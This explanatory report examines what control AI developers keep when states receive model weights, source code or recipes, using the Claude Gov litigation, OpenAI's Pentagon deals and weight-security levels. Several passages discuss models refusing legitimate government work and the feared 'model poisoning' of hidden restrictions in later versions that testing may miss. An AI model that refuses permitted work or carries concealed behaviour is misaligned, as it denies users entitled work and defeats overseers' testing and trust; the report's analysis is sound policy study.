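# Sharing AI model weights and source code with a powerful state: copying, lost leverage, dependence and undue influence

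## What a developer can hand to a state, and what it gets in return

A company that builds advanced AI models usually keeps them on its own computers, or on those of a cloud firm acting for it, and customers, including governments, send questions over a network. Some governments want more access than this. A government may offer the developer a defence agreement and ask in return for "the code", meaning whatever files would let it run the model on its own machines, look inside it or change it. This is an access deal, in which the state gets to use, inspect or possess a model and the developer gets something in return. The developer needs to know exactly which files the state wants before it answers, because there is no reliable way to take back copied files if the state stops paying a year later.

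In July 2025 the US Department of Defense made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's AI office said the purpose was to build agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers and describes plans for prototypes in fields from logistics to "warfighting". The official announcement did not mention weights or source code. It also did not specify the missions, as *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) points out.

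### Weights, source code and recipe

The word "code" covers three things that a developer can hand over separately.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. RAND, an American research institute, counts them among the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of the money spent on data, computing and research. A state that receives only the weights can use the model without doing any research of its own. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material to change its behaviour. It does not automatically get all the developer's safeguards, the technical limits on what the model will do. Refusals that the model learned in training come with the weights, but the filters and monitors around the model are separate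 software. The state also does not get any better model the developer later builds.

Source code is the set of human-readable programs that train, run and safeguard a model. It can't produce answers without the model's weights. A reader can see how the developer built its filters and where they look weak, and could in principle repeat the training, at full cost. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) groups source code with documentation and training data rather than with the model's internals. Under this scheme, an auditor can have complete access to the weights without seeing any of the source code.

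The training recipe is the data choices, settings and know-how that go into making the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the know-how. It distinguishes a recipe, which gives its holder the capacity to build models, from weights, which provide a capability that works at once. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Such methods are very valuable, and the paper reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

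However, a recipe is useless to a holder that lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, unless it sells the recipe to someone who has them. A recipe is also hard to deliver because some of it is in researchers' heads and message threads. The value of a contract that promises "the full recipe" therefore depends largely on how much staff time comes with it.

A state that has all three, along with the chips and engineers, can run today's model and build its successor without the developer's help. A state that lacks the chips and engineers can do little with the extra files except read them.

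Others can also copy some of a model's abilities even if the developer hands over nothing. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, and it requires only the chance to ask the original model a great many questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, among the techniques that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading US models using roughly a tenth of the computing power.

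### Levels of access

AI auditors distinguish between levels of access to a model, and the same distinctions apply to governments. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model questions and read the answers, while one with white-box access has the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to also being able to inspect every component.

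A useful middle option is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run whatever tests they like on the model's internals through an interface that never releases the file. In their comparison of audit techniques, this permits every test that full possession permits, including fine-tuning, and rules out only copying the parameters. Inspection on the developer's premises can work the same way, inside what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a clean room, an isolated environment for handling sensitive information. A state that wants to find out what a model can do therefore loses little by leaving the weights with the developer.

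Who can monitor a model depends on who runs the machines. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that an organisation which deploys somebody else's model has the prompts, the logs and the record of what the model did, even if it has never seen the weights. An outsider who sees only the model's answers needs cooperation from whoever holds the rest of this information.

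Six levels of access divide the practical powers as follows. A contract may forbid things that the technology allows.

| Level of access | Who can copy the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can monitor its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a hosted model | Developer and its cloud firm; the state can collect answers for distillation | Developer | Developer, through its logs; the state sees its own questions and answers | Developer |
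| Hosted access in a classified cloud | Developer, or the cloud firm acting for it | Developer, if it can get updates onto the network | Whoever runs the servers; the developer as far as its cleared staff can see | Cloud firm or state; the developer only if it has a way in |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Developer; inspectors study the weights but cannot take them away | Developer; inspectors may fine-tune a test version | Developer, which can also watch the inspectors | Developer |
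| Delivered copy | State | State in practice, whatever the contract permits | State; the developer learns what the state reports | State |
| Delivered copy with the right to retrain | State | State, by right | State, including versions the developer has never seen | State |
| Full source code with the recipe | State | State, which can also build successors | State | State |

The classified cloud is the least settled of these. Hosted access means that the state uses the model on machines where the developer, or a cloud firm acting for it, keeps custody of the weights, but that alone does not settle who can reach the model. OpenAI's own account of its contract, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, describes a cloud-only deployment in which cleared OpenAI staff stay "in the loop". It also says that OpenAI runs the safeguards, has full discretion over them, and supplies no "guardrails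 off" models. Anthropic, by contrast, has no back door into its models once they run inside a national security system.

A delivered copy of a model sits on systems that the state or its contractor controls. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers there and at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. By August 2025, Venado was running the o3 model on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Engadget's *OpenAI partners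 with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models in nuclear security, but these reviewers can only object to a use, since OpenAI cannot switch off a computer it does not own.

Anyone who holds a model's weights has the technical means to retrain it, so the difference between a copy delivered with the right to retrain and one without it is mostly legal. The right still matters to a government that intends to keep its contracts. A researcher at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, told Sandia Lab News that commercial language models often fall short on nuclear-security questions because the specialised data never leaves the laboratories. The laboratories responded by training their own prototype across three sites, sharing the weights between sites but not the data.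 They treated the data as secret and the weights as shareable, which is nearly the reverse of how a developer sees them.

### Two kinds of defence agreement, two kinds of state

"Defence agreement" can mean a military supply contract, under which the state buys tools or services for its armed forces. Such a contract has a price, dates and a termination clause, and a developer that thinks the state has broken the terms can usually go to court. The July 2025 agreements are of this kind. The term can also mean a promise by the state to protect the developer from spies, hostile governments or even physical attack. That promise has no delivery date, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering a state to defend a company. Its value depends on whether the state will still have a reason to honour it when the developer needs protection. A deal can also combine the two, as when a developer accepts a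 modest supply contract because it hopes for protection that no clause mentions.

It matters just as much whether the state is the developer's own. A home state has jurisdiction over the developer's staff, buildings and exports, so it can often order what a foreign state would have to buy. The developer has rights in the home state's courts, and its employees may vote there. A foreign state can offer money, market access and diplomacy, but it may need the home state's consent before it receives anything. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", wherever that person was. An allied government that relied on hosted access to those models would have lost it through a decision that neither it nor Anthropic had made.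 Asked whether such moves contradicted Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI, the State Department replied that technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible. The home state's power to cut off hosted access gives a foreign state a respectable reason to want its own copy, and gives the home state a reason to refuse.

### What states offer

- Money is the simplest. A ceiling of $200 million is the most the department may spend under the agreement, however, and does not oblige it to spend that much.
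- Security clearances let the developer's staff work on secret uses. Without them a developer may have no view at all of what its model does on a classified network. A state that grants clearances can also withdraw them.
- Help against spies becomes more valuable as the spies get better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for training know-how, and the top two involve shielded facilities and staff vetting to government standards. Some of those measures, they think, may be out of reach without a government's help.
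- Legal protection moves a risk from the developer to the state. Under US law, for instance, a patent holder must sue the government, and not the contractor, over an infringement that the contractor committed for the government with its consent.
- Permits cover data centres and power supplies and, lately, release itself. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol from all but about 20 approved customers at the administration's request.
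- A developer in a smaller country may want protection by a stronger one, against theft or coercion that its own government cannot prevent. It would then be giving its weights to a state in which it has few legal rights and no vote.

Developers also hope for goodwill, which is not written into any contract. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the Los Alamos deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration. Engadget called it an apparent attempt to curry favour.

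### Dependence and undue influence

Several of these offers create a need for more of the same. Dependence is how much one party would lose, and how long it would need to recover, if the other withdrew. A restaurant that runs its bookings, tills and payroll on one company's software depends on that company if switching would take two months and lose it half its trade, but depends very little if a rival could take over by tomorrow morning, however many hours a day the staff use the software. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of dependence. One of Keating's interviewees was surprised how fast people at Los Alamos "became dependent" on the new model, but he was describing demand. Judging the laboratory's dependence in the stricter sense would require knowing what its researchers would do the week after losing the model.

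Influence is undue when it comes through hidden channels, or through a dependence that leaves the other side no realistic way to refuse. Suppose a landlord asks a tenant, a week before the lease is up for renewal, to put a poster for the landlord's political party in the window. The lease doesn't cover posters, and the tenant has nowhere else to live. A clause against pets is also influence, but the tenant read it and signed. Access deals can fall between the two. A state that controls a developer's permits may put its request for the weights in a public contract, and the developer may still have had no realistic way to refuse. A developer can also gain undue influence over a state, once a ministry cannot do its work without the model.

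### Why governments ask

A government can have legitimate reasons for requesting access, the most obvious being defence. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that the people who defend a country should have the best tools available, and the Pentagon platform it describes serves 3 million civilian and military personnel. Hosted access can meet much of that need, but it works less well where the network connection is poor or the data is too secret to leave the building.

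Officials also want access so they can test models before release, for example to learn whether a model can find and exploit flaws in important computer networks. An executive order of June 2026 set up a nominally voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days. The level of access testers need depends on the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model and recommends grey-box access, which shows testers some of the internals, for a significant jump in capability. Even the white-box tests at the paper's highest access level do not in themselves require the state to own a copy of the model.

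A state's most direct reason to want its own copy of a model's weights is continuity of supply. A supplier can go bankrupt, tighten its usage policy (the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with the model), or fall out with its customer, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026. Weights on a government machine keep working in all of these cases, though they slowly fall behind the newest models.

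Another argument for sharing is that a private board alone should not control a technology this powerful. The public could gain some control if the state held the weights or owned part of the company. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (James, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering giving Washington a share worth about $42.6 billion, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American laboratory to pay into a public fund like Alaska's. A 5% stake would give the public part of the proceeds but probably little say over the model.

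## What control a developer keeps once a state runs the model

A developer can limit how people use its model in five ways. It can train the model to refuse some requests, add filters and monitoring, write a usage policy into the contract, replace the model with a changed version, or switch it off. It can do all five when the model runs on its own servers. When a state runs the model, the model initially keeps its trained refusals and the usage policy still formally binds the state, but the developer may be unable to monitor the model, correct it or switch it off.

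The best evidence of how much control a developer keeps comes from Claude Gov, a set of Claude models that Anthropic makes for national security users. The US Department of Defense has used them since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. From autumn 2025 the department pressed Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes. Both had to consider how much power a developer has over a model it has already supplied. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the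 more detailed answer on 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Most of her technical facts come from one witness, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who had an interest in showing that his company was powerless. The government had just as strong an interest in contradicting him but offered no evidence against him, and it relied on his description of how the department tests new models. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at an earlier hearing a government lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed Claude. The government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update one without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way. The facts therefore look fairly solid for this product.

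### What happened to each layer in Claude Gov

Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so a copy run by a state can turn down requests without Anthropic's involvement. These refusals can also block legitimate work, because a question about how a pathogen spreads reads much the same whether an epidemiologist or a poisoner typed it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

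The agency needed the developer's help there, but anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Trained refusals therefore last after delivery only while the holder wants them or lacks the staff to remove them. It is unclear whether the Department of Defense could retrain Claude Gov this way, because Anthropic supplies the model either to the department or to a prime contractor, and a contractor might keep the weights where the department's engineers can't access them. The developer's loss of control is well documented, but Judge Lin did not need to decide who gained it.

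On the commercial version of Claude, filters and monitors can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. The department could still use the scores, for example if its own inspectors wanted to find out whether an analyst was misusing the model. But Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it cannot use them to check whether the department is keeping to the contract.

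The contract had already become looser. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but kept the two bans. Judge Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see the department's prompts or directly observe how it uses the model.

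A developer in this position depends on others, such as someone at a contractor or a journalist, to tell it about a breach. Even asking about one can make the state distrust the developer. In its case against Anthropic, the government cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive, speaking to a firm that supplies the department with software, questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic took no known step to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to it. The department still listed the question among its reasons for distrust. If a developer can enforce a clause only by asking how the customer is using the product, and the customer treats the question as hostile, the clause gives the developer less control than its wording suggests.

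The argument over an "approval role" is another example. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic wanted such a role in the chain of operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. An officer in the middle of an operation might reasonably object to that. But apart from any refusal trained into the model, nothing in the software would have stopped the department from breaking the contract by going ahead without a call and dealing with the legal consequences later.

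Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model the way a software maker can patch a program already on a customer's computers. The model does not change or degrade on its own, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces it completely. The cloud firms and the department first run their own tests, giving the new model prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with a baseline and with people's responses. Anthropic can answer questions and respond to feedback, but it does not run or supervise these tests. The department can decline the new model and keep using the old one.

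This protects the state against sudden changes. It also removes one of Michael's worries, that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, because Anthropic cannot feed data to a static file. However, the developer also cannot repair its own mistakes. If Anthropic discovered a serious fault in a model the department was already using, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but the faulty copy would keep running until someone on the state's side took it down.

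Anthropic has no off switch either. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the break on 27 February, he ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while the department changed suppliers. The department's chief information officer then gave its branches 180 days to remove the company's products. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, so nobody learned what would have happened if he had tried to cut the department off. He could presumably have withheld staff and new models, but the copies already in service would have kept working.

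### The present copy and the next one

The government did not concede any of this at first. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so. A week later he filed another declaration, which discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might train a hidden flaw or restriction into a later version before handing it over.

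Judge Lin counted this shift against the government as a sign that its stated reasons were not the real ones. As a claim about control, though, the later version is much better than the earlier one. It requires only that Anthropic trains the models, which nobody disputes, and doesn't depend on Anthropic having any access to the department's machines.

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by a law firm critical of the ruling, notes that the government had by then dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department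 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing things the company does not want.

The two courts' views of the facts are compatible if we distinguish the model in use from the one that will replace it. Suppose the department installs one model in January and expects another in June. Anthropic can do nothing to the January model once it is installed, but until June it decides almost everything about the next one, including what it will refuse and how good it is at each kind of work. The department can test the June model and reject it, but it will then still be using the January model while everyone else moves to newer ones.

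Katsas had made much the same point when he questioned Anthropic's lawyer in May. He said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the department would need three months later. His reason, quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), was that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". A developer has the most influence over a state that already has a copy when each new version is much better than the last. If models stopped improving, the department could keep the January model for years, and Anthropic's influence would shrink to almost nothing.

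The control a developer keeps also depends on how much testing can uncover. A developer can use its control of the next version openly, by announcing that the new model will refuse a certain kind of work, so the state knows what it is being offered. It could also, in principle, hide a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao raised the department's worry that Claude is opaque, which is a real problem with every large model. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss the one situation in which the model behaves differently, so a clean test result makes a hidden restriction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

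Any company that supplies an AI model can shape its next version. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and she added that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The department therefore can't remove this risk by switching to OpenAI, Google or xAI. The argument against Anthropic in particular has to rest on how likely the company is to misuse this ability.

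The judges disagreed about how likely that was, and about how likely the law requires it to be. Lin found no articulable reason to think that a company that had argued its case openly for months would turn to secret sabotage. Huamani reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the company's conduct mattered, not its motives. Lin's scepticism seems well founded on the narrower question of whether an ordinary developer would risk its entire business by poisoning a model for its own government. The majority's worry looks more plausible when applied to restrictions that a developer believes in and routinely builds into its models.

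Anthropic has no switch to shut down Claude Gov, though a passage in the majority opinion might suggest one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. A model can still refuse a task at a critical moment because of something it learned in training months earlier, even if no one at the company knows about the operation. The evidence that Claude Gov would do this is thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, but Anthropic had since resolved them. The refusals at the public health agency, which the government cited repeatedly in the California case, involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

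On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if a rehearing changes the legal result, it is unlikely to change the technical facts, on which the two sides largely agreed by the summer.

### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

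OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department for classified networks on 27 February, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted use for all lawful purposes but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into OpenAI's systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, which draws on New York Times and Axios reports. OpenAI relied on these safeguards to keep the model's behaviour within bounds, whereas Anthropic had a contract that banned two uses but no technical means of enforcing the bans.

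The three elements that OpenAI describes (cloud-only deployment, its own safeguards and cleared staff) could each do some good, but they catch different things.

"Cloud only" means that the model runs in a data centre and not at the "edge", on a computer inside the equipment itself. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so the rule keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that have to work without a connection. It does not keep the models' answers out of weapons that stay connected, or out of a target list that a person copies from one system to another. Running in the cloud also makes it practical to keep logs and replace a model quickly, because the model runs in fewer places. But Claude Gov reached the department through partners' platforms too, with cloud firms testing each new version, and Anthropic could neither see nor alter it there. A developer's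 control depends less on where the servers are than on who has administrator rights on them. If OpenAI operates the safeguards on the classified network, as it says it does, it has a kind of control that Anthropic lacked.

A filter can stop a request whose wording reveals its purpose. It works much less well on a request to sort 3,000 phone records by who met whom, because the task is the same whether the phones belong to a foreign militia or to people in Ohio. The filter has access to the text and perhaps the data, but not to any warrant. An analyst can also divide a job into steps that each look harmless.

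The Decoder points out that Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, with a person involved before the weapon fires, while Altman speaks of "human responsibility for the use of force", which someone can assign afterwards. A filter that reads prompts cannot reliably check either condition. And since OpenAI agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes, blocking a lawful use would put it roughly where Anthropic was in February, with a supplier's technical limit stopping the department from doing something it believes it has a right to do. It is unclear which promise would take precedence, OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards or the department's freedom to do whatever the law allows.

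Cleared staff can notice things that a filter cannot, because they work beside the people who use the model and may hear what a project is for. Altman said that OpenAI would embed its engineers with government personnel on classified projects to ensure that the models are secure. An engineer who sees something worrying can object on the spot or tell a manager with the right clearance, but usually can't tell a journalist or a colleague without clearance. The engineers also see only the projects they work on, and an office that wanted to avoid their questions could try to do without them. Engineers described as "in the loop" may have the power to suspend the service, or may only be able to complain.

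Outsiders can check very little of this. They can read what OpenAI and the department publish, but they can't inspect a classified network to see whether a filter is running or who reads its alerts. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which later leaked and became part of the California court record, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". His claim should be treated with some caution because he had just lost the work to OpenAI, and the litigation did not test it. OpenAI also has an interest in having its own description believed.

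### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept obtained some contract papers by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the department, labelled P00003, which includes a clause calling for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

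OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, OpenAI had rejected the wording, and the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael's office, suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract.

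OpenAI's denial is more credible because it is specific and the release of the final contract would expose it if it were false. The lawyer's first answer makes the denial less credible, though less so after the retraction. Whether or not the denial is true, the department did ask for the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. We would also expect this request from a customer that does not control the weights, because a state with its own copy and the right to retrain it would have less reason to ask the developer for a more compliant model.

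How much the clause would have changed depends on what it measures. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model turns down. Suppose the department sends a model 100,000 requests in a day, and 50 of them ask for help with the mass surveillance of Americans. A model that refuses only those 50 has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which most people would call minimal. A model that refuses nothing has almost the same rate, 0%, but lacks the safeguard that Anthropic fought over. The wording could also be compatible with OpenAI's statement that it supplies no "guardrails off" models, because a model trained to refuse very little can still sit behind a filter that blocks some requests. The page Biddle reproduces is heavily redacted, so if the parties agreed on a definition or a test, readers cannot see it.

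The signatures also predate the agreement on classified networks by three weeks. Even if the clause is genuine, it would not show what OpenAI's models refuse on those networks today. To find out, someone with access would have to give the models the requests and publish the results. The people with access are the department's staff, its contractors and OpenAI's cleared engineers.

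## How a state's copy can reach competitors

A developer that delivers a model to a state may end up competing against its own work, even if the state never intended that. The state could use its copy to build a rival system, or pass it to a company it favours. Officials and contractors who worked with the model could take what they learned to another firm. A third party could steal the copy from the state. The damage depends on which files the state holds, because a competitor needs only the weights to use the existing model but at least part of the training recipe to build a better one.

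### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit network link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, moves 10 billion bits a second, so it can copy the file in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the copy takes about 27 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower. Either version also fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

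The file's size does help a defender who controls outgoing transfers. RAND's 2024 study of model weight security counts size as an advantage because large transfers are easier to notice, and its stricter measures include hardware that caps how fast data can leave. At one megabit a second, the same terabyte would take about 93 days to copy out. Some experts RAND consulted thought such caps very useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. But once a copy is on a state's machines, the state decides whether to cap transfers.

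Unlike a model's weights, the ideas used to build it can leak without anyone copying a large file. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

### The state builds a rival

With only the weights, a state can run the model for as many of its agencies as its hardware allows and stop paying for the hosted version. It can also distil the model by training a new one on its outputs, which is much easier with a copy than from outside. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A state with its own copy needs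 no accounts, and the developer has no logs of its queries. The new model would not contain the developer's weights, so proving where its abilities came from could be difficult.

The weights also reveal a little about how the model was made. RAND noted that a holder might work out a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can expose some of the methods used to produce them. They reveal much less about which data the developer discarded or which experiments failed, which a state would need to know to build a better successor. Source code would also save the state's engineers time, because software for training a large model across thousands of chips is difficult to write.

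Most governments probably don't want to sell chatbots, so a developer is more likely to lose the state as a customer than to face it as a competitor, unless the state owns companies that sell abroad.

### A favoured contractor or national champion

A state that doesn't want to run an AI business can give the material to a company that does. It may have a good reason, as when a defence ministry helps a second supplier to avoid depending on one. The group of recipients can also grow without anyone planning to favour a particular company. For example, the US early-access framework allows for "trusted partners" as well as government testers.

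With the weights alone, the contractor could host the developer's model for government users and charge less than the developer, because it spent nothing on training. Selling the same model to the public would be riskier, because the developer might recognise its model's behaviour and sue. Using the recipe would be safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some training methods are virtually invisible from outside a company, so a contractor could use them for years in a model that looks entirely its own.

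High-speed rail offers a precedent for this route. In 2004 the Japanese manufacturer Kawasaki agreed to transfer bullet-train technology to a state-owned Chinese train maker as part of a large order. Within about seven years the Chinese company was building faster trains and seeking patents abroad. Kawasaki complained that the designs were derived from its own, while the Chinese side said its engineers had improved the technology enough to make it theirs. The deal included designs and help with production as well as finished trains, so it was more like selling the method for training an AI model than selling the model itself. Kawasaki also knew what it was selling and was paid for it, so the deal was at worst a bad bargain rather than a theft.

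### Staff who move to other firms

Staff who move to a competitor can take what they know about a model with them, though nobody can memorise a trillion weights. A civil servant who has spent a year fine-tuning a model will remember what it does badly and which kinds of data helped, which might save a new employer a few months. Someone who has read the source code knows how the filters work. The greatest loss comes from people who have learned the training recipe, because they can use it at a new firm without taking any files.

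Experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruiting insiders and similar human methods as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. People can also take files with them when they leave. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry group on AI security, recalls a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

A developer can bind its own employees with confidentiality agreements and search their devices when they leave, but it can't do this to a ministry's staff or a contractor's engineers. The state can threaten those people with heavy penalties for leaking classified information, but a company's trade secret does not become classified just because a government has a copy. US rules on former officials mostly limit lobbying of their old agencies and do little to stop an engineer from joining a rival laboratory.

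The risk that a state's copy reaches competitors therefore depends heavily on how many people the state gives access to it. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to accept travel restrictions and live on site. A state does nearly the opposite if it shares a recipe across several agencies to get its money's worth.

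### Theft from a second custodian

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to resist.

| Level | Attackers the system should resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
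| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A year later, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, though she stressed that this was her own assessment. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's security standard covered broad, untargeted attacks by state programmes, but the company expected to need a higher standard to stop state-level adversaries from stealing weights. A determined intelligence service can therefore probably steal from a developer already, and a delivered copy gives it a second target.

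The state's copy adds risk even if the state guards it better than the developer guards its own. If the developer's copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the state's copy has a 1% chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is about 3%. RAND similarly notes that thieves can still steal a well-protected system's weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Backups, test servers and contractors' machines each add another copy that could leak.

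The combined risk can fall if the state also helps to protect the developer. Suppose that government vetting and intelligence warnings cut the developer's own risk from 2% to 0.5%. The combined risk would then be about 1.5%, which is lower than before the deal. This is a serious argument for cooperating with a capable state, but the improvement comes entirely from the help, so the developer would be safer still if it received the help and kept the only copy.

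It isn't obvious whether a state or an AI company would guard the weights better. RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret compartmented information, which some governments have provided for decades and no AI company has. But in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. Criminals built one of them into the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The Central Intelligence Agency lost a large collection of its own hacking tools through an insider at around the same time. Both agencies had strong reasons to guard these files, but the files were much smaller than a frontier model, so the comparison exaggerates how easily weights would leak from the same agencies.

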